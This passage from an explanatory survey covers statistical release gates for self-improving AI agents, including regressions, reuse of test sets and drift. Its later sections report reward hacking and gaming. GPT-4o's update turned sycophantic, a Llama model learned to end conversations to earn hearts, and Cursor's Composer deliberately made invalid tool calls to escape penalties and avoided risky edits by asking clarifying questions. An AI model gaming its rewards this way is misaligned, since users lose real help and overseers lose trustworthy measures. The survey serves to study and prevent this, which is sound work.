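*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple count instead of a significance test. The system writes skills for agents that work with electronic health records. It tests each candidate on up to 36 earlier cases, half that the agent had passed and half that it had failed. The agent has usually changed since then, so the system first reruns the current version on all of them. Compared with that rerun, a candidate must pass more cases in total and must not fail more of the previously passed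 ones. Because the second rule limits only the number of failures, a candidate can still break one previously passed case if it repairs another.

On the benchmark MedAgentBench, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, solved 40.6% of test tasks without skills and 88.8% with GRASP's skills. Without the limit on regressions, it solved 81.8%. With no gate, it solved 63.5%, or 40.1% if the system also wrote only one candidate at a time instead of four. When Moll and colleagues ran the tests but ignored the results in choosing an edit, the agent solved only 67–71%, so the gain from the gate came from using the test results rather than from the extra computing.

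A test with 18 previously passed cases can easily miss a regression. An edit that breaks 5% of the cases that the agent solves has a 40% chance of breaking none of the 18, and one that breaks 13% has an 8% chance. The gate may have worked well on MedAgentBench because the training tasks were of only eight types and the system balanced the test cases across them, so an edit that harmed one type would probably have caused at least one failure.

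Moll and colleagues then added the same gate to five other methods of learning from experience. When each method proposed one change at a time, the gate raised scores on familiar types of task by 1.6 to 15.0 points but didn't help with unfamiliar types. The researchers attribute GRASP's better results on unfamiliar tasks to its small skill library, which the system can rewrite and prune.

AgentDevel, Zhang's release system, also compares verdicts case by case but leaves the thresholds to the operator. It checks whether most of the fixes address the fault the candidate was meant to repair. In a run on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the gate accepted a candidate with 38 fixes and 4 regressions and later rejected one with 42 fixes and 28 regressions. A rule based on the average would have accepted both, since each fixed more cases than it broke.

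Zhang measured the gate's effect on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. The regression rate was 3.1% with the gate and 14.8% without it. Four releases exceeded a preset limit on regressions without the gate, compared with none with it. Yet the agent without the gate scored slightly higher on the final test, at 35.0% against 34.2%. The gate prevented many regressions but did not appear to produce a better agent on average.

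AgentDevel counts regressions on the same development cases that guide its edits. The final agent passed 78.5% of those cases but only 34.2% of the test tasks, which suggests that the edits fitted the development cases too closely. A low regression count on such cases is weak evidence that the agent will keep working on new ones.

HarnessEvolve checks each edit for copied answers and surplus examples before measuring its performance. A model scores each edited file from 0 to 1 for leaked questions and answers. If the score is above 0.8, the optimiser gets the edit back with an explanation and may revise it up to three times. A paired comparison on the training cases would miss copied answers, because each one would count as a win.

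The performance gate in HarnessEvolve then compares the candidate with the current agent on the latest batch of 40 training cases and the two batches before it. The candidate must do at least as well on the latest batch and may lose up to 2.5 points, or one case, on each earlier batch. A candidate that gains nothing and loses two cases could therefore pass and become the standard for the next candidate, which could lose more. To limit this, the system chooses the accepted version that scores best on a separate validation set after each pass through the data. Jiang and colleagues didn't test HarnessEvolve without the performance gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

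### Declared goals, protected abilities and hard limits

Counting wins and regressions doesn't reveal whether a candidate improved what the shop wanted to improve. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a framework called Evidence-Governed Evolution, in which the operator decides this before seeing any results. A candidate must satisfy three requirements:

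- It improves at least one declared goal by a meaningful amount, δ, compared with the current version.
- It loses no more than a small margin, ε, on each protected ability, compared with a fixed earlier version.
- It meets every hard constraint, such as limits on tools, data access or spending.

For the refund agent, the goal might be to raise the share of correct decisions on late returns by at least 3 points. Handling disputed returns and handling clearance goods might be protected abilities, each with a margin of 1 point. The £200 limit on refunds without staff approval could be a hard constraint, so no improvement elsewhere could make up for breaking it. CARE's combined score, by contrast, lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on the other.

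The first two requirements apply to the lower confidence limit of the difference, not to the observed difference. This matters especially for protected abilities, because a test that finds no loss may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority test is designed to rule out a loss larger than a set margin.

Suppose the shop tests the candidate on 200 disputed returns, and it fixes eight and breaks eight. The observed difference is zero, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is a loss of 3.3 points, so the candidate fails if the gate allows a loss of at most 1 point. If the candidate kept fixing and breaking cases at these rates, the shop would need about 2,200 cases to rule out a loss of more than 1 point.

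Evidence-Governed Evolution also accounts for the possibility that the judge favours the candidate. For each new candidate, a trusted procedure such as blinded human review scores a fresh sample that the judge has also scored. The rule then subtracts an upper estimate of the judge's error in the candidate's favour. Fiedler's advice to check a judge separately on each system addresses the same concern.

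The framework has been tested only in simulation. Lonkar generated random scores for 3,000 series of ten candidates, and about half of the candidates were harmful. When the judge's scores were 25 points too high for every candidate, the rule without judge calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, while the rule with calibration accepted none.

Calibration failed when the sample misrepresented the judge's bias. In another simulation, the judge overrated candidates by 25 points in the test but by only 5 points in the calibration sample, and the rule accepted a harmful candidate in every series. This could happen at the shop if staff calibrated the judge on plain returns and then used it on disputed ones.

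### Why protected abilities need a fixed reference

Suppose the shop allows each release's success rate on disputed returns to be up to 1 percentage point lower than the previous release's. Twenty releases in a row could each lose the full point and still pass, and the agent's success rate would fall from 79% to 59%.

In medicine, this gradual decline is called bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies it by simulating successive software updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without error-rate guarantees. Two policies that controlled error rates also controlled bio-creep, and still approved most of the beneficial changes that the other policies would have approved.

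A fixed reference stops losses from adding up across releases. If the shop compares every release with January's version and allows a loss of at most 1 point, the twentieth release has to meet the same standard as the first. The shop needs to keep January's version working, including access to its model, so that it can run that version and the candidate on new cases.

The reference will eventually go out of date. Lonkar allows the operator to replace it after testing the new reference against the old one, with a separate margin for that step. The largest possible loss from the original reference is then

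ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρₖ₋₁

Here ε is the margin for the latest candidate, k is the number of times the operator has replaced the reference, and each ρ is the margin for one replacement. With 1-point margins and three replacements, the agent could lose up to 4 points. If the shop replaced the reference after every release, the limit would grow by a point each time, and the original problem would return.

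The formula assumes that the shop measures the ability the same way, on the same mix of cases, throughout. That assumption fails when a rule changes, as the return period did. The shop would have to write new answers for the affected cases and set a new baseline, while still comparing unaffected abilities with the old baseline.

### What a strict gate costs

A strict gate rejects some candidates that are better than the current version. Suppose a candidate would fix 4% of the shop's difficult cases and break 2%, raising the true success rate from 75% to 77%. On 200 cases, it would pass a one-sided 5% test only about one time in five. The shop would need roughly 1,000 cases, each run with both versions, to give it a four-in-five chance of passing.

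Stronger guarantees need more data. In Lonkar's example, a candidate that beats the required threshold by 10 points needs about 17,000 test cases and 68,000 calibration cases for each measure. These figures rise with every candidate because the rule limits the chance of an error over the whole series. By the hundredth candidate, the total is about 232,000 cases. The calculation is deliberately cautious, and other statistical methods could need fewer cases. Even so, the shop's staff could not review 68,000 cases for every prompt edit.

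In the simulations, the good candidates were 25 points better than the current version, but the calibrated rule accepted only 53–76% of them when it had 5,000 cases for testing and 5,000 for calibration. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them.

A gate can run fewer cases by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies the betting method behind e-processes to paired cases. The stake starts at 1, and the gate multiplies it by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each regression. The candidate passes if the stake reaches 20, so eight wins in a row at the start are enough. If the cases run out first, the candidate fails.

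Shawn tested this on small Qwen models that rewrote their own prompts. Each starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Under the simple rule of keeping any change that raised the score, 30–42% of accepted changes brought no gain on fresh questions, including 10–33% that did harm. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer test questions. But removing the instruction raised accuracy by more than 50 points, which almost any test would detect. With a milder instruction that left 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14. The simple rule gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted did harm.

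The losses can be much larger. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and compared several gates, with eight runs in each setting. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, runs that used a one-sided exact test at the 5% level ended below runs that used the simple rule, by 7.4 points for a small model and 12.3 points for a larger one. Some of the test sets had only 16 questions. The smallest result that passes the test is five wins with no regressions, which is a rise of 31 points on a set that size, so the gate would reject most real improvements.

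Hu and Tang also tried a gate that used evidence from earlier runs about how good proposals usually were. If measurement errors are independent, the measured gain in this kind of gate must exceed

−μ × e²/s²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is how much true effects vary, and e is the standard error of the test. If proposals lose 3 points on average, true effects vary by 4 points and the standard error is 3 points, the threshold is 3 × 9/16, or about 1.7 points. Doubling the standard error raises the threshold to 6.75 points. This approach improved single decisions on fresh cases, but over whole runs it ended 2.1 points below the simple rule, which could be chance.

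These results seem to conflict with SAGE's gains in all 20 settings. The starting point may explain the difference. Hu and Tang's models began with a one-sentence instruction, and on TREC, 75–100% of the first rewrites improved it, so a strict gate could reject many useful changes. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of proposals were improvements. A team might therefore use a looser gate while building an agent and a stricter one once the agent works well and serves customers.

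Adding test cases can help where a stricter threshold doesn't. With the simple rule, increasing the test set from 16 to 256 questions raised the final gain on TREC by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one, but made no clear difference on a mathematics task. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) uses a looser threshold than 5% significance but a fresh batch of cases for every round.

The shop can also avoid discarding a candidate just because there is too little evidence. Lonkar recommends recording inconclusive results separately from failures, although the current version stays in service either way. Candidate A, with four wins and no regressions, would be worth testing again on a new, larger set of cases whose size is fixed in advance. Candidate B should go back to the optimiser along with the 20 cases it broke.

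## What happens when the same tests decide many releases

The significance tests in a release gate assume that nobody used the test cases to write or choose the candidate. A learning loop soon breaks this assumption. If the shop's optimiser proposes four candidates a week and the gate runs them all on the same 200 refund cases, the gate makes 208 comparisons on those cases in a year, and each result can influence what the optimiser proposes next. The test score can then keep rising while the agent serves customers no better.

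### Three ways for a useless candidate to pass

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of false promotion: choosing the best of several candidates, testing many times, and writing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same cases.

A loop that picks the best-scoring of several candidates tends to pick one whose score is too high by chance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose four candidates are all exactly as good as the current version. If each measured difference has a standard error of 3.3 points, as candidate B's did, and the four errors are independent, the best-scoring candidate will look about 3.4 points better than the current version on average. About 2.4 points is more realistic for rewrites of one prompt, which usually share part of their error because the loop compares them all with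 the same current version.

The more candidates a team tests, the more likely a useless one is to pass by luck. A test at the 5% level passes about one useless candidate in 20. If the shop tested one useless candidate every week, the chance that at least one would pass within a year would be 93%, even if staff wrote new cases for every test. The usual correction divides the 5% among all the planned tests, so each candidate needs stronger evidence to pass.

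That correction fails when candidates depend on earlier results. Suppose the optimiser tries 40 arbitrary rules for borderline refunds, such as favouring customers who mention a birthday. Each rule changes the decision in one test case, and half of the changes happen to be right. The optimiser puts those 20 rules into one prompt, which wins 20 cases and loses none. The chance of a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so the prompt passes easily, even after a correction for all 41 tests (the 40 rules and the combined prompt), although the rules do as much harm as good on new customers.

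The study of this problem, known as adaptive data analysis, owes much to work on reusable held-out sets, notably *The reusable holdout* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, *Science*, 2015). As Lonkar summarises it, repeated adaptive use of held-out cases can invalidate ordinary tests, and reusable-holdout methods control how much information about the cases leaks. In theory, the worst case is severe, but Sun and colleagues note that people who reuse public benchmarks often overfit them less than the theory allows. Teams therefore need to measure the size of the problem in their own learning loops.

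### How far test scores exceed real performance

Hu and Tang measured the effect of reusing the same tests in experiments with Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model saw four failures and wrote four new versions of its instructions. Under the simple rule, the loop kept the best-scoring version if it beat the current one. The loop usually ran for 20 rounds, with the same test questions in every round, and Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 held-out questions.

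Their selection model treats a measured gain as the sum of three parts: the candidate's true gain, an error that all four candidates share, and an error of its own. The share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is then

s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is how much the candidates' true gains vary, and e is the typical size of a candidate's own error. If s is 4 points and e is 3 points, 64% of the lead is real. With a quarter as many test questions, e doubles to 6 points and only 31% is real. In the experiments with 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead remained on other questions, depending on the model and task. The formula's predictions were off by about six percentage points on average.

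Keeping only candidates with positive results adds to the overstatement, especially when most candidates are harmful. Most were harmful after the first rewrite, even when stronger models proposed them. If a candidate is really 3.3 points worse than the current version and the test has a standard error of 3.3 points, the candidate would still beat the current version about 16% of the time. When it did, it would look 1.7 points better on average.

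Hu and Tang's main study, whose design they fixed in advance, compared test sets of different sizes under the simple rule. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final test score minus accuracy on the 600 held-out questions.

| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
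| Question types (TREC), 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Question types (TREC), 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Bank customers' messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On the bank messages, the loops with 16 questions logged a gain of 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly.

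The excess also affects later decisions, because once a lucky rewrite becomes the current version, the next candidate has to beat its lucky score on the same questions. This may explain why later changes in the 16-question runs were overstated by only 5.2 points each, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for new questions. Reusing questions can therefore make the simple rule stricter than it looks, although Hu and Tang didn't isolate this effect.

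### Prompt optimisers and unused cases

Established prompt optimisers have the same problem. Hu and Tang tested GEPA and MIPROv2 with 16 validation questions. MIPROv2 writes a pool of instructions and then searches among them. In a long run on TREC, GEPA gained 45 points by its validation score, but the real gain was 18.5. When GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimised, it gained a further 25 points by validation score on both TREC and the bank messages, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively. MIPROv2 overstated its results by at most about 7 points, on the bank messages, where it returned prompts slightly worse than the original. These figures don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

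Hu and Tang propose scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop has never used for selection. This takes 128 extra runs, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 test questions uses on candidates. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. However, the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a single audit of this size could easily show no gain even when the loop is useful.

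A small audit is less useful when the selection set is already large. With 256 selection questions, the loop's own report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for an audit on 64 questions. The shop's 200 cases are closer to this situation, so an audit on 64 unused cases would remove the bias but be noisier than the score the shop already has. To measure a gain of a few points, the shop would need a few hundred unused cases.

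### Limiting the error of each decision

An audit measures a loop's actual gain, but it doesn't prevent bad promotions along the way. PACE, Shawn's betting gate, addresses each decision separately. If a candidate is no better than the current version, its stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the required 20.

The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so if the optimiser proposed 100 useless candidates, PACE could promote five of them on average. The limit also assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on the test cases. Shawn's loops reused the same 40 questions in every round, and Shawn describes the effect of that reuse as an empirical question that the theorem doesn't cover.

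In these small experiments, the limit on single decisions was enough to stop most pointless changes. In one set of runs, the agent's answers varied at random and there was no large improvement to find. The simple rule made 13 to 21 changes per run on the mathematics task, and 72–100% of them brought no gain on 120 separate questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started. Shawn also tried a rule that limits false promotions over many rounds, but at its strictest setting it missed a large planted improvement.

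### One error budget for the whole run

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to limit the chance of even one false promotion across a whole run that uses the same test cases throughout. The gate reports to the optimiser only which candidate it promoted, if any, and withholds all scores and individual case results. The optimiser can use a separate development set without restriction.

Under this restriction, the test cases can influence the optimiser only through the gate's decisions, so each possible sequence of decisions leads to one particular set of candidates. To account for reuse of the tests, the gate can count these sequences in advance and require enough evidence to cover them all. In the example of the 40 arbitrary rules, the optimiser received 40 yes-or-no answers, which could have led to about a trillion different prompts, so a one-in-a-million result among them is unremarkable.

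REUSE starts with an error budget α for the whole run. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The first two factors divide the budget among rounds and among possible numbers of promotions. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in a promotion. The last factor is the product of Kᵖ, which accounts for the choice of candidate in those rounds, and K, which accounts for the choice in the current round.

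Half of δ can go to the promotion test, the exact test on wins and regressions, and the other half to a lower limit on how much the agent has improved. With α = 0.05 and four candidates, the first round gives δ = 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 4) = 0.003125, so the test's share is about 0.0016, or 1 in 640. Nine wins with no regressions have a probability of 1 in 512, which is too high, so the candidate needs ten, which have a probability of 1 in 1,024.

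By round 10, after two promotions, there are 36 × 16 = 576 possible histories, and the requirement is much stricter:

| Stage | Possible histories | Error level for the test | Wins needed with no regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 in 640 | 10 |
| Round 10, no earlier promotions | 1 | 1 in 35,200 | 16 |
| Round 10, two earlier promotions | 576 | 1 in 122 million | 27 |

Promotions raise the requirement much faster than rejections do, which quickly exhausts a small test set. The shop's current version fails 50 of the 200 difficult cases. Together, the first two promotions would need at least 25 more wins than regressions. That would leave at most 25 failures, so no candidate could reach 27 wins in round 10.

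The guarantee also covers only the kind of task that the test cases represent. The 200 cases are deliberately difficult, so they can't show that a candidate is better on refund requests in general. The shop would need a random sample of requests to show that. At a 5% failure rate, 200 random requests would contain only about ten failures. To pass even the first round, a candidate would have to fix all ten without any regressions.

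### REUSE in practice

The experiment used far larger test sets. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine-learning program. The program classified rows of a data table called Covertype into two groups, a very different task from conversation with customers. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used a fixed test set of 2,000 or 10,000 rows, plus 50,000 other rows to check whether the promoted changes were real improvements.

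With 2,000 test rows, up to 20.7% of promotions under the other methods were false. REUSE made about 96 promotions in 30 runs, and none was false. The simple rule of promoting the best candidate made roughly 390 promotions, 75 of them false, yet it improved accuracy by 7.04 points, almost the same as REUSE's 7.02. Those mistakes must have been small, or later changes must have made up for them.

A version of PACE that used a fixed number of cases made four false promotions in about 192 and improved accuracy by 6.45 points. A plain correction, which divided the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, made no false promotions but gained only 2.35 points. REUSE's advantage over the plain correction isn't obvious from the formula, because with eight candidates its test is stricter from the first promotion onwards. Sun and colleagues also describe a variant that picks one candidate on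 development data before the test, which makes the early thresholds much easier to meet.

### Limiting the share of bad promotions

An operator may not need to rule out every false promotion. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of promotions that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance. Its gate, TRUST, uses a bet much like PACE's but changes the stake a candidate must reach.

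With a 10% limit over 20 rounds and default settings, the first candidate must raise the stake from 1 to 200. If the gate promotes the first four candidates, the fifth needs to reach only 40, because one mistake would then be a smaller share of all promotions. Promotions therefore make TRUST more lenient but REUSE stricter. A language model can also shift more of the budget towards candidates that look promising.

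TRUST corrects for reused test cases by subtracting an amount from each measured gain. The operator sets the size of this deduction by choosing β, and the gate scales it by the share of cases it has used before. With β = 0.01, the gate subtracts 2 points when every case is old and 0.4 points when a fifth are. The guarantee holds only if reuse inflates the measured gain by no more than the deduction, and the operator has to judge whether it does because the inflation can't be observed directly.

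In tests on answering questions from texts and writing programs, 45.6% of the changes that the simple rule accepted made the agent worse, compared with 2.8% of those that TRUST accepted. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5 points under the simple rule and less than 0.1 with TRUST. Gao and colleagues also report that TRUST had the highest average final gain, at 24.8 points.

### Do stricter gates produce better agents?

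These results appear to conflict with Hu and Tang's, since none of the rules that they tried over whole runs reliably beat the simple one. The studies differ in models, tasks, measures and test-set sizes:

| Gate | Models | Tasks | Test cases | Bad changes, compared with the simple rule | Final performance, compared with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test at 5%, in Hu and Tang's main study | Qwen2.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Sorting questions and bank messages, school mathematics | 16 or 64 | Fewer | Clearly lower on TREC with 16 cases, mixed elsewhere |
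| PACE | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | School mathematics, science questions | Usually 40 | Far fewer | Similar for a large planted gain, lower for a smaller one |
| SAGE | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.6 | Mathematics, spreadsheets, search, office documents, household tasks | Not reported | Fewer regressions in 19 of 20 settings | 8.7 points higher on average |
| REUSE | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Classifying rows of a table | 2,000 or 10,000 | None, compared with about 19% of promotions at 2,000 cases | Almost identical |

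Counting harmful changes separately from final performance resolves much of the conflict. In Hu and Tang's runs with 64 questions, the simple rule made 111 changes, 34 of them harmful, while the exact test made 28, five of them harmful. So the strict test prevented bad changes there too, but it also prevented many good ones. Final performance with the exact test was 3.9 and 6.2 points lower than with the simple rule on TREC, where there was much to gain, and 3.8 points higher on mathematics, where there was little.

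With 16 questions, the exact test accepted only three changes in 32 runs. None did harm, but the loops hardly improved. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, points out that a gate that accepts nothing lets through no harmful updates, but its learner makes no progress. It recommends also counting the useful updates that a gate rejects.

Of the gates in the table, Hu and Tang didn't test SAGE or REUSE, and they tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions with new questions. With 16 questions, the simple rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while PACE raised it by 0.02, mainly because it changed almost nothing. PACE, the stricter gate, lost its advantage in the trials with 128 questions, where it raised accuracy by 0.43 points per decision and the simple rule raised it by 0.50.

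SAGE and TRUST remain the best evidence that a stricter gate can also lead to a better final agent. Both used more capable models than most of the other studies, although the gains Wang and colleagues report for SAGE may be partly due to a weak baseline. Nobody has yet compared all these gates on the same loop with the same number of test cases.

Final performance is also an incomplete measure for a deployed agent. If a bad release raises the refund agent's failure rate from 5% to 6%, it causes 100 extra failures a day until it is replaced. A later release may bring the rate back down, but it doesn't help the customers the agent has already failed. This is another reason to use a stricter gate once an agent is in service.

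### Why drift weakens every guarantee

All these guarantees concern the tasks that the test cases represent. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes two ways the test cases can fail to represent the real tasks. The real tasks can change from one round to the next, and the test cases can differ from the real tasks at any given time. Either problem can make a correctly tested promotion harmful.

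A candidate might cut the refund agent's failures on disputed returns from 21% to 16% but raise those on plain returns from 1% to 2%. In January, when 40% of tasks are disputes, it would lower the overall failure rate by 1.4 points. If disputes later fell to 10% of tasks, the same candidate would raise the overall rate by 0.4 points compared with the version it replaced. A stricter test in January would not have helped, because it would only have measured January's benefit more precisely.

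A promotion can also cause drift. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that a deployed edit changes the distribution of tasks on which it is judged. For example, if a new version approves disputed refunds more readily, more customers may start disputes. The paper's gate is meant to correct for this change, and it allots each successive edit a smaller share of a single error budget. The drawback is that the gate may keep rejecting edits indefinitely.

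Lonkar states that the guarantees of Evidence-Governed Evolution don't extend to arbitrary changes in the distribution. The shop can reduce the risk by checking the result separately for plain and disputed returns to learn which mixes would reverse it. It can't do this for a kind of request that doesn't exist yet. When a drift detector detects a change in the mix of requests, the shop should therefore question its past promotions as well as the current failure rate.

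### What it costs to refresh the test set

New test cases solve the reuse problem and can make the test match current requests again. Lonkar's framework requires a new sample for each candidate, drawn after the optimiser has finished with that candidate.

Shawn objects that an agent rarely has a steady supply of fresh labelled data. The shop receives 10,000 new requests a day, but correct answers to them are scarce. If a member of staff needs ten minutes to check the order and the policy and record the right decision, 200 cases take about 33 hours. Doing that every week would take up most of one person's working time. The thousand or so cases needed to detect a 2-point gain reliably would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work.

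Simulation can make new test cases much easier to produce. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares a simulated robot agent that had edited itself with its unedited version. The researchers fixed the tasks and the analysis in advance, ran each task from 48 random starting points that no earlier evaluation had used, and computed the test once. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts, compared with 41.6% for the unedited one, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.9 to 5.2 points. Generating new starting points takes only computing time, but testing on them can't show whether the simulator resembles the real world, and tests with simulated customers would have the same limitation.

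The shop could also refresh part of the test set at a time. If it drew a random 200 cases for each round from a pool of 1,000 labelled cases, only about a fifth of the second round's cases would have appeared in the first. It could also replace some of the pool every month and give the retired cases to the optimiser to learn from, which would make further use of the staff's work. This would keep the tests current, though the optimiser's learning material would always be somewhat out of date.

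Using new test questions in every round doesn't make a lenient release rule safe. In a small trial with three runs of each kind, Hu and Tang gave the simple rule 64 new questions per round. The rule accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result makes sense if most proposals are harmful. With new questions, the current version can't keep a lucky score from an earlier round, so a harmful candidate gets another chance to beat it each time. A team that uses new questions should also use a stricter rule.

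How often to refresh the tests depends on how quickly the agent and its tasks change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimates how long an evaluation of one deployed agent stayed informative. After about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's performance had grown as large as the biggest change seen after any release, but the data were compatible with anything from one to 21 weeks. The time between refreshes would be shorter for an agent whose supplier can change the model without notice, and longer for one that runs on fixed versions.

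## How a loop can make an agent worse while its scores rise

Larger and fresher test sets protect a loop against lucky scores, but not against real changes in behavior that raise scores while making the agent worse. An agent can learn to earn good ratings in ways that don't help users, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also lose a behavior that nobody tests, such as refusing harmful requests, while improving at everything the tests cover.

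### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison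 that isolates the effect of the ratings.

The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small live trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who talk to each candidate, said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it.

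OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update was the testers' unease. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said that launching was "the wrong call".

The live trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones. The model would probably have done well in the trial whether it had become more useful or merely more agreeable.

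The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the live trial looks good. The company also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, giving hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model first. It hadn't announced this update, which it had expected to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

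### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment at Meta that measured a similar effect. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but different weights on a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would react to the message with a heart. Real users did this for about one message in 1,000. In the live trial, each version answered at least a million prompts.

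| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in offline helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The third version, trained with the highest weight on hearts, learned to end conversations for no reason and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Per million messages, it earned about 280 more hearts than the first version and sent about 21,000 more messages containing "bye". Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first.

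A release gate based on predicted hearts would have passed this model. Across ten earlier model versions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts, and they correctly indicated that the third version would receive the most hearts. The predictions were accurate, but hearts were a poor measure of the model's quality. Han and colleagues recommend using such predictions only alongside separate checks, including tests of helpfulness and factual accuracy.

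The predictor also sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Removing some of these examples from the training data made little difference.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Software in the editor turns the user's actions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current checkpoint, converts the signals into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint on its test suites and deploys it if there are no significant regressions.

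The five-hour cycle matters because the training data should come from the version being trained. Data from an older version makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In live trials with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures also closely resemble the reward signals used in training, so they have the same weakness as the ratings in OpenAI's trial.

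Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those tasks from counting against it. Suppose a success scores 1 point and a failure scores −1. If Composer succeeds at a task 20% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures. In the example, an invalid call would then score −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

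A second problem, which was harder to spot, was that Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't penalize asking too many. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function.

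Avoiding risky work can even raise an agent's scores. Suppose users keep 95% of 800 easy edits and 50% of 200 risky ones, which is 86% overall. If the agent stops attempting the risky edits, the share kept rises to 95%, but users lose 100 edits they would have kept. The refund agent could similarly raise its success rate by passing every disputed return to staff.

### Do real users expose cheating?

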